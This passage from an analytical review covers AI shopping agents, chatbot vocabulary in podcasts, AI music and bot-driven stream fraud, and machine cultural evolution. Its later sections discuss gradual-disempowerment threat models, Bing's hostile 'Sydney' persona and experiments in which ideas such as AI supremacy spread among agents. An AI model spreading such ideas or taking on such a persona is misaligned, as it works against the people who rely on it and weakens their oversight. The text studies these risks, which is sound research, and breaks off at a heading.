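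An early lead could also sustain itself, since more sales bring more reviews and agents prefer products with many reviews. But market responses can erode that lead. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market and found that agents' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day. Whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices. A popular haulier, for instance, can run out of lorries. Distorted choices don't always harm buyers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites theoretical work in which they lead to lower prices.

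### What shoppers gain

Agents can save people time and compare more products than a person would have the patience to. Suppose 30 shops sell the same kettle at prices spread evenly at random between $80 and $120. A person who checks three shops can expect a lowest price of $90, while an agent that checks all 30 can expect about $81. Even a careless agent that picked at random among the five cheapest would pay about $84 on average, which is still less than the person would pay.

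Agents may resist some sales tactics. Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta's Muse AI goes shopping?* describes one user's assistant that booked a haircut and reported turning down a $76.50 extra. An agent may also miss a discount code on a banner and choose a more expensive offer that it can verify.

Evidence that AI helps shoppers find products that suit them better is mixed. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which sellers' AI shopping assistants increased sales and reduced returns, and fewer returns suggest that customers got products that suited them. In the e-book experiment, people enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but they were no more confident that their book was a good fit and no more likely to say they would read it. About a third of shoppers in Salesforce's data said that AI tools often introduced them to new brands, which could help small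 companies.

These benefits depend on which shops an agent can visit. Amazon has blocked Muse since September, citing concerns about customers' data. Inside Retail reports that Amazon also worries that people could buy through Muse without seeing adverts. In the kettle example, losing ten random shops would raise the expected lowest price by only about 60 cents. Losing the shops that are usually cheapest would raise it more. An agent that can buy from only one shop cannot compare prices between shops.

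## Chatbot phrases in human speech and AI songs on streaming services

Cultural change is harder to observe than a purchase, but researchers can use records to count the words people say and the songs they play. It helps to separate supply (how much AI-made material exists), exposure (how much of it people read or hear) and adoption (whether they take it up, such as by using a word themselves or choosing to play a song again). A huge supply can reach almost nobody, and people can encounter something every day without adopting it.

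### AI's favourite words in writing

The supply of AI text has grown quickly. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026) ran detection software on 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The software makes mistakes, since it also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021.

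On these newer pages, words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. Nearly all of that rise came by early 2024. The share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship has more than doubled since then, so newer models probably use these words less.

Languages other than English are affected too. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their use rose by 15%, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%.

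Some changes in vocabulary come from new subjects. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found a significant change in the use of 13% of the words in its sample of scientific writing. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers had a language model paraphrase older papers, which changed the style but kept the topic. Almost all the words that changed in both comparisons were general words rather than technical terms.

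*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counts just over a thousand affected words and calls this negligible next to the tens of millions of different words in its data. But most of those are presumably rare names, symbols and misspellings. A fairer measure would be the affected words' share of all the words in the text, counting repeats.

None of this shows that people have adopted the words, because someone who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT may never say "delve" themselves.

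### Looking for the words in speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They first had several GPT models edit scientific abstracts and compared the results with the originals to find words the models overuse. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. If one abstract in 10,000 contained the word before editing, nearly 4% would afterwards.

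The researchers then transcribed English-language podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that had at least two speakers and that a trained classifier labelled as spontaneous speech. They used the same transcription software throughout. YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" from about May 2020, most likely because YouTube changed its software.

For each word, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. This estimate, called a synthetic control, is a weighted average of the frequencies of other words whose use had followed a similar path over the previous six years. The researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning. If people say "delve" where they used to say "explore", "explore" becomes rarer, and comparing the two would exaggerate the change. They chose the comparison words from those that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

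The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | – |
| Mixed sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 95% interval for the rise in science and technology podcasts runs from 22% to 63%. The researchers applied the same procedure to 100 comparison words, and none rose as much. In the mixed sample, which is closest to podcasts in general, the early rise is weak and the later fall is better supported (95% interval −57% to −7%).

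Words other than "delve" also changed. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overuses most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly. Eight declined, two of them clearly. The average change in trend implies that the 36 words were roughly 11% above their synthetic controls after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also give a figure of about 50%, but that is the median of the words' individual peaks.

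*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) is a smaller study of 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, with the same number of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. The weighted average for the 20 words also rose significantly, while their synonyms showed no clear change.

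"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the rise in the larger study. The difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence of a failure to replicate because the word was so rare. It occurred only about 31 times before 2022 and 50 times after it, which gives a 95% interval from about −6% to +130%.

The change is also small as a share of what people said. Combined use of the 20 words rose 4%, from 214 to 223 uses per million. The largest increases were in rare words such as "boast" and "surpass", while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common.

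### Scripts, fashion and changing speakers

AI-written scripts could explain some of the rise in chatbot words in speech. The classifier that Yakura and colleagues used to detect spontaneous speech was about 90% accurate. If one in ten of the episodes it classed as spontaneous was scripted, the scripted ones would have to contain "delve" more than five times as often as before to produce a 44% rise overall. That seems unlikely but possible, given how heavily GPT-3.5 overused the word. Hosts may also read out prepared questions in an otherwise spontaneous conversation.

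Fashion is harder to rule out. Anderson and colleagues note that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which may have amplified an existing trend. A synthetic control allows for a steady earlier trend, but not for one that would have sped up without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no comparable change. The change was largest when they placed the break in September 2023, ten months after the release. Words take time to spread, so the delay is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but other causes in 2023 are also possible.

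The speakers may have changed too. Comparing the same podcasts before and after helps, but guests change and some shows get longer. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones. Topics also matter, because people on a podcast about AI will say "align" more often now that researchers talk about aligning models with human values. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record both their speech and their use of AI.

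### Mug or cup

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change the words people use. In a guessing game, 496 people read a chatbot's descriptions of pictures and then described the pictures aloud. The researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms the chatbot used for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

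This is good evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, at least for a few minutes. But participants thought they were describing the new pictures for a future player, so they had some reason to keep the game's vocabulary. The effect was also about as large as in studies of conversations between people. Unlike a person, though, a chatbot favours the same words in conversations with hundreds of millions of users.

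The podcast data can't show which speakers used ChatGPT. Some may have learned "delve" from AI-written articles, or from colleagues who had.

The later decline of "delve" has two likely causes. People may have begun to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models use it less. GPT-5 even makes it rarer when editing scientific abstracts. But avoidance probably explains much of the early decline, because use in podcasts began to fall in mid-2024, when the new default model, GPT-4o, still multiplied the odds of the word by about 40. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have attracted less mockery and remain more common than expected.

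### Whether writing with AI makes ideas more alike

Shared ideas matter more than a shared vocabulary, and experiments on ideas can control who gets help from AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers each wrote four creative metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and others thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The two AI groups included 228 non-native speakers. Software then scored how similar each metaphor was to the others in its group, with higher scores meaning more alike.

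| How people worked | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain their own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ideas from AI made the metaphors more alike, while AI help with explaining them had no significant effect on their similarity. However, when the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the responses within each AI group were more alike than those in the group without AI. People who thought of their own metaphors and had AI help explaining them still had different ideas but expressed them in a more similar style.

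*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also found that AI editing changes style a good deal. On a scale where 0 means identical word use, most essays revised by their own writers scored 0.2 to 0.3 against the first draft, while AI revisions averaged 0.476.

Earlier studies generally found a loss of variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but were more similar to each other. It also cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay. That comparison probably overstates the effect on writers who use AI for only part of the work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that much of the research has this problem, including an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays.

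Dong and Yakura cite two studies in which people who thought of ideas before consulting AI kept more original ones than people who started with it. But in their own experiment, 351 evaluators generally gave higher ratings to people who got ideas from AI, so a writer who wants a good rating has a reason to ask for ideas first. This is a small-scale example of the undirected version of the claim, as each writer gains a little and the collection becomes less varied.

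### More songs than listeners

It's uncertain where people who use chatbot vocabulary picked it up. AI songs are easier to trace because software can often identify them, but few people may be listening to them. The best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has scanned uploads for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits from concern about AI music.

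The table combines Deezer's figures as reported by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), CelebrityAccess in *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026), The Decoder in *The flood of AI music*, and Wendel in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The last column follows from the other two.

| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
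|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of non-AI tracks barely changed between April 2025 and April 2026, so AI songs seem to have added to the supply without replacing human ones. In July 2026, AI songs exceeded half of daily submissions to Deezer for the first time, and the company announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*.

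Yet AI tracks receive only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent. Taking the upper figure for both, real listening to AI tracks made up about 0.45% of all plays.

Streaming fraud is also common outside AI music. CelebrityAccess reports that 8% of all plays on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. Fake plays of AI tracks would account for at most about 2.6 of those 8 percentage points, so more than two thirds of the fake plays were of other music.

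### How fake listeners earn royalties

Streaming services generally pay royalties from a shared pool, divided in proportion to plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to share among 200 million real plays, or half a cent for each. Someone then uploads songs and programs bots to play them 2 million times. The bots' owner collects about $9,900, and a band with 100,000 plays gets $495 instead of $500 because each play is now worth slightly less.

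Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used fake accounts to stream songs for royalties from 2017 to 2024, with as many as 10,000 accounts at once. Kumar's *AI tools, fake songs, and $10M fraud* reports that Smith projected in 2017 that he would get 661,440 plays a day, worth $3,307.20, or half a cent per play. At that rate, an account that played three-minute songs around the clock would earn about $72 a month, well above the price of a normal subscription.

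Smith's fraud didn't depend on AI at first. He began with a small catalogue of his own music, but songs with too many plays attract attention. A total of 661,440 daily plays would give 100 songs about 6,600 plays each, but 200,000 songs only about three each. In a 2018 email quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, Smith wrote that the scheme needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". An AI music company supplied enough songs to hide the fraud, at times delivering thousands a week.

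In April 2023 the bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times through family plans on YouTube Music, according to NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs*. Hardly anyone had heard the songs, yet Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had only 9.3 million plays on the same plans.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit nearly $8.1 million. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) describes the prosecution as the first federal criminal case of its kind. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months. The defence wanted probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. That may well be true, as with the band that lost $5, but the losses added up to about $8 million.

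### Real listeners

Deezer's low listening figures for AI tracks may not apply to other services, because Deezer excludes these tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that recommended them could give them far more exposure, since ranking affects what people choose.

Data on people who switch to Deezer give some idea of what happens on other streaming services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that over 53,000 people joined from other services in October and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Large playlists are likely to include at least one AI track even if such tracks are rare. If everyone had 300 tracks, and 0.28% of all tracks were AI-generated, about 57% of people would have at least one. Detection errors could also inflate the figure. If the software wrongly flagged one human track in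 1,000, about a quarter of people with 300 human-made tracks would appear to have an AI song.

In the accompanying survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer contrasts this with the 57%, but the two figures describe different people. Still, many listeners probably have AI songs without knowing it.

The listening test in Deezer's 2025 survey is decent evidence that some AI songs pass as human, but not a reliable estimate of how often they do. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% "couldn't tell the difference". If people had labelled each song by tossing a coin, 12.5% would have got all three right, but only 3% did. Either these songs misled people, or the scoring counted something else, such as "don't know" answers. Three songs are also too few to represent AI music in general.

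People may not want AI music even if they can't recognise it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year, and 41% wanted to filter it out.

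People may be more willing to accept AI as a tool for musicians they already like. In the same survey, 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. According to a Rolling Stone investigation cited by The Decoder, leading producers and songwriters already use AI generators but keep quiet about it for fear of a backlash. Deezer's figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so a hit with an AI-generated melody recorded by a human singer and band would presumably count as human music.

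## Whether culture could evolve among AI agents

In most of the cases so far, a person made the final choice by clicking a title, picking a book or playing a song. The most far-reaching form of the undirected claim is that AI systems could gradually take over the choosing and copying too. Ideas, styles and beliefs that suit machines might then crowd out those that suit people, without anyone intending it.

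Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define culture in *Machine Culture* as information that people acquire from each other and that can affect what they do. To evolve, culture needs variation (several versions of something, such as a recipe), transmission (people pass versions on) and selection (some versions spread more than others). Versions can also become common by luck, which is called drift. Software already plays a part in variation, transmission and selection.

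| Step | Recommender systems | Chatbots and other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Add nothing new, but give creators a reason to make what the system promotes | Recombine existing material and sometimes produce something new |
| Transmission | Change whom people learn from, for example by suggesting accounts to follow | Teach and explain, and pass on biases in their training text |
| Selection | Decide which items people see | Learn from people's ratings which kinds of answer to give |

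The board game Go provides the clearest example of a machine adding variation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they improved sharply after the match. Players also began to use moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had tried. But Go players can judge a move by whether it helps to win, and most of culture has no such agreed test.

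### The argument from the Xhosa cattle-killing

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out, and that this has always been a safeguard for culture that people rarely notice. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out.

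Diseases face a similar limit, because a germ that kills people too quickly has little chance to spread. But the limit applies only to the species in which the germ mainly spreads. A virus that lives in bats can be extremely deadly to the few people who catch it, since it doesn't need them to spread. Kulveit argues that if ideas could spread mainly among AI systems, harm to people would no longer stop them. Kulveit doesn't expect a repeat of the cattle-killing, and thinks it more likely that some ideas will persuade people to put a lot of resources into spreading them.

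In an early and harmless case, AI systems came to recommend a pizza recipe that people were unlikely to have settled on by themselves. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to the sauce to keep the cheese on, an idea that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

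This argument is part of a broader one that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and traditions needed people to pass them on. If AI fills these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Problems in one area can also spread to the others, since culture shapes what voters and customers want.

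Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change in two ways. Selection may start to favour whatever AI systems easily understand and pass on. Change may also speed up, leaving people less time to develop resistance, as they slowly did to spam. In the milder outcome, human culture thrives but matters less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the worse outcome, people can no longer follow the culture around them or benefit from it.

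### A model of an idea with two kinds of carrier

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the argument needs. Let a be the share of all copying that machines do. An idea's fitness, meaning how well it spreads compared with ordinary ideas, is then

fitness = (1 − a) × success among people + a × success among machines

Fitness measures how well an idea spreads relative to ordinary ideas, which have a fitness of 1. A hypothetical idea might have a fitness of only 0.5 among people, because it harms them, but 1.5 among machines. Each round of copying multiplies the ratio of this idea to ordinary ones by its fitness.

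| Machine share of copying | Fitness | Share of all ideas after 50 rounds, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | almost 0% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.1 | 54% |

The idea dies out while people do most of the copying, but it spreads rapidly once machines do slightly more than half. A society near that point might get little warning, because a rise in the machines' share from 50% to 60% reverses the outcome.

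The result depends heavily on the figure of 1.5 for the harmful idea's success among machines. If machines copied it exactly as often as any other idea, that figure would be 1, and the idea's overall fitness would stay below 1 until machines did all the copying. At a machine share of 60%, its fitness would be 0.8, and it would still die out, but more slowly. For the idea to spread, machines would have to copy it more often than other ideas for some reason, as well as being unaffected by the harm.

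The model also assumes that people and machines copy from a common pool. If AI agents copied mostly from each other, a strange idea could become common in their conversations but stay rare among people. That might do little damage if those agents controlled nothing important.

### Indifference, and who pays for the machines

Readers who commented on Kulveit's essay raised a similar objection. One pointed out that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to carry them, yet there are more than nine million Xhosa today. Another asked why ideas that don't depend on people should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. This is a strong objection to any claim that machine culture would tend towards human extinction, but a weaker one to the claim that it could do harm, since harm doesn't require hostility, as when motorways kill hedgehogs.

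The old safeguard may also have been weaker than the essay implies. The cattle-killing prophecy had a deadline, and the ancestors' failure to appear was reason enough to stop believing it. Beliefs that are harder to check can last a long time while harming the people who hold them. One reader mentioned the toxic elixirs of immortality that people in China took for centuries. If human culture has always tolerated a good deal of slow or hidden harm, machines would remove less protection than the essay suggests.

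People also still choose and pay for AI systems, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that they select among them by cost, usefulness and harmfulness. An agent that neglects its work to spread a doctrine will probably annoy its owner, who can switch it off. This limits harmful ideas in a new way, through the owner's patience rather than the carrier's survival. The limit would fail if the idea didn't interfere with the agent's work, or if owners had stopped checking or had come to believe the idea themselves.

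Another reader complained that writing about gradual disempowerment is too abstract and asked how things would go wrong. Kulveit replied that people might decide AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and hand over their resources, or "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them as puppets. They might also retreat into artificial pleasure, accept ever less freedom in the name of preventing harm, or fund an ideology that claims to have solved morality. The reader found these examples useful but not alarming, since people who give their fortunes to a dubious AI cause would, in the reader's view, only be wasting their wealth, as people have always done.

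Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how many people do it and whether they can undo it later. Someone who buys a bad painting can sell it, but a society that transfers its property and votes to machines may not get them back.

One reader compared the threat to social media, which already spreads ideas whether or not the people who carry them are sensible or powerful. This reader thought mild versions of the threat likely and, assuming that people have trustworthy AI advisers, guessed a probability of about 10% for versions that threaten humanity's survival. Others argued that people with wealth and loyal AI systems could protect themselves unless AI became superhumanly persuasive. Kulveit answered that wealth is no protection, because culture shapes what people want to do with it, and that superhuman skill isn't necessary. The philosopher Will MacAskill, for example, is not "super-persuasive"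 but helped to build a movement that convinced many people to give away money and change careers. The example is a good reply to the point about persuasion but less good as a forecast, since the movement had to compete with many others and most people never joined.

### Moltbook

Language models settle on common conventions in laboratory games, but those games had fixed rules and a few hundred players at most. Moltbook, a Reddit-like network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch, seemed to offer a much larger test. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, it launched on 28 January 2026, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the company. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February.

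Within days, agents on Moltbook appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, inventing a secret language, denouncing humanity and founding a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. Screenshots spread around the world. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) investigated how much of this came from the agents. This was in doubt because security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed, and because anyone could, for a while, post as any agent.

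Li's method relies on the timing of posts. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, which activates them on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, but a person who tells it to post will disrupt that pattern. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 12, 1 and 6 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

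The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The autonomous group was about 1,500 agents, or under 3% of all agents in the data.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent decides at each visit whether to post. If it visited every four hours and posted at random on half its visits, it would score about 0.7 and fail the test for autonomy, even if no human had intervened. A single long gap can raise the score even more. An agent that posted 30 times, every four hours except for one 48-hour gap, would score about 1.5. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, so a perfectly regular agent could look human-influenced unless the calculation excluded that gap.

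Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because a simple script can post someone's adverts every two hours. The agents Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that visits every four hours makes only six visits a day, so many must have been following some other timer.

Li used the shutdown as a check, because it reset the agents' logins and their owners had to reconnect them. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people were behind them. But elsewhere in the paper Li states that the autonomous agents resumed before the human operators did, so the check adds little support.

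The evidence about the viral episodes is better. Li traced six themes to the first agent that posted about each:

- Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with agents that posted irregularly.
- Anti-human manifestos began with an agent in the unclear range. They fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, which Li attributes to people no longer promoting them.
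- The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions to agents.
- The origin of the secret-language posts remained uncertain.

The manifestos could have faded because the joke got old, but separate investigations also found evidence that people were involved. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. People probably drove most of the famous episodes, though nobody knows what share of ordinary posts they wrote.

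For cultural evolution, though, what happens to an idea after it appears matters more than where it came from. Even if people invented Crustafarianism, agents could have spread it. About 91% of the material on these themes appeared in new posts and only 9% in replies, so not much of it spread through conversation. Agents could still have copied each other's posts, but detecting that requires a different kind of test.

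### Whether agents influence each other

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such influence on Moltbook. They first checked whether agents moved towards the kinds of post that had earned them votes. For each block of ten posts by an agent, they measured whether the next ten were closer in meaning to the best-rated or the worst-rated posts in the block. The result was indistinguishable from the one they got with randomly shuffled votes. They also compared 20 posts from before and after an agent commented on someone else's post. The agent's writing didn't become more like that post than like a random one from the same day.

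Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. Among 3,528 agents, 73.5% wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions after their most popular post than before it. However, the study did not compare this change with ordinary drift, and it also shows agents moving away from their self-descriptions over their first five days anyway. Feng and colleagues also argue that popularity makes agents post more, but on average only 30.6% of an agent's posts came after its most popular one, which if anything suggests the reverse. The tests with random baselines are more convincing.

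Other studies help explain why agents on Moltbook could look like a society without influencing each other much. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that activity and popularity were spread unevenly among about 185,000 active agents, much as they are among people. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that new hard limits in the platform's instructions changed behaviour overnight, while uniform vocabulary and a flattering tone persisted and probably came from the underlying models.

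Better evidence of transmission comes from a small public wiki. In June 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents, each taking a timed test, used it to leave notes for one another. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so one group could pass things on to the next only through the wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 1,201 of the usernames and what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

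The agents mostly copied one another. If a page took up a fifth of the recent edits, a newcomer chose it about a fifth of the time. Newcomers also built their usernames from pieces of recent ones, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout", and only 6% of the pieces were new. In a simulation, newcomers copied name pieces at random and invented one 7% of the time. They produced 252 different pieces, close to the 256 that the real agents used. Similar models of copying fit the rise and fall of baby names.

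Agents also copied wording, such as whether to call the fourth round of a test "R4" or "#4". The researchers described the choice between two forms, A and B, with this formula:

chance of writing A = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × share of A on the page

Here μA is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and μB is the reverse. Their sum, which measures how often agents follow their own habits, averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capital letters. If each generation copied only the one before, the gap between what it inherited and what the model would have settled on anyway would halve in about seven generations for coined terms and about two for the habits. Local traditions among such agents may therefore not last long unless something renews them.

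The wiki therefore had variation and transmission, but the simulation of usernames worked without selection. That makes it a case of drift, whereas Kulveit's argument requires machines to favour some ideas over others. The record also doesn't come from an experiment, and agents on the same page often had the same task, which may explain some of the similar wording. Still, De Marzo and colleagues point out that such a population is easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the convention for the rest. Mistakes can spread the same way. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes a separate message board on which later agents accepted an earlier one's wrong interpretation of how their task was scored.

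These results don't necessarily conflict with the ones from Moltbook, because agents may readily copy text they can see but quickly stop being influenced by it. The wiki study measured what agents wrote while they could see other agents' text, whereas Li, Li and Zhou measured whether agents still wrote differently many posts later.

### Personas that people pass on

A chatbot persona could also spread with people's help. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became available for training later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1. They see Sydney as an early cultural strain that machines reproduce easily.

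That is plausible, but models are also trained on a lot of science fiction about unstable computers, which could explain the same behaviour. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the Sydney conversations. Companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent such behaviour, so people still have a lot of influence over which personas survive.

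A more recent example is "spiralism". One reader of Kulveit's essay describes spiralism's followers as willing carriers who help AI personas communicate online and who resisted the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This anecdote doesn't show how many people are involved or whether they picked up the persona from one another.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Mind Viruses*. They used artificial selection to produce ideas that spread from one AI agent to another, on subjects from whale welfare to AI supremacy. Whatever the subject, the successful versions tended to develop the same style, with talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance, mirrors and echoes. If models already associate this style with ideas that spread, similar personas could appear in thousands of separate conversations without spreading from one to another. Counting them would then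 overstate how contagious they are.

The experiments also suggest that harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The idea of AI supremacy took hold among agents built on three of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task were more susceptible, and a brief warning made agents almost immune. But each team had only six agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that larger networks would give more contagious versions of an idea a chance to develop.

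No people took part, so the experiments can't show how readily users would spread such a persona. A better test would compare people who come across one online with similar people who don't, and measure whether the first group's chatbots adopt it more often. The old limit still applies to a persona that relies on devoted users, because it loses its carriers if it ruins them.

### The case for plural governance

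Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that governments shouldn't wait for such evidence. People notice when they lose a job or a vote, but culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge a cultural loss, so they may not feel that anything is wrong. Sahoo therefore proposes rules that apply in advance, at four levels:

- An index would track how much of culture people still make, select and take part in, and how diverse AI output is.
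- Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed seats for minority cultures, would set binding priorities.
- Legal standards would put those priorities into practice, for example by requiring AI companions to disclose what they are and letting communities restrict the use of their cultural material in training.
- An international body would coordinate the rules and could recommend pauses.

Sahoo calls for many assemblies because applying a single set of values everywhere would make culture more uniform. Sahoo argues that a uniform culture is more fragile, like an ecosystem with few species. The warning is sensible, and it applies to any attempt to protect human culture by defining it.

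The proposal's index is a proxy, so companies could improve their scores by paying people to put their names on AI-made songs. Developers would also need permission to release new kinds of cultural AI, and a government could use this requirement against art it dislikes. The claim that people won't notice their loss is hard to test, because contentment would count as a symptom of that loss.

Much of the agents' behaviour on Moltbook came from the platform's instructions and the underlying models. The companies responsible for those instructions and models could change that behaviour directly, without waiting for an assembly to agree on what a culture values.

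## Courts, regulators and platform defences

A person who sues a platform has to show that it injured them. Regulators can often act even if no one was injured, for example when a company has ignored an obvious risk or failed to label an advert. A platform that deletes fake accounts only has to establish that they were fake, not that they changed anyone's mind. In 2026 an American jury considered whether a platform's design had damaged someone's health, which is the hardest of these claims to prove.

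### The case of K.G.M.

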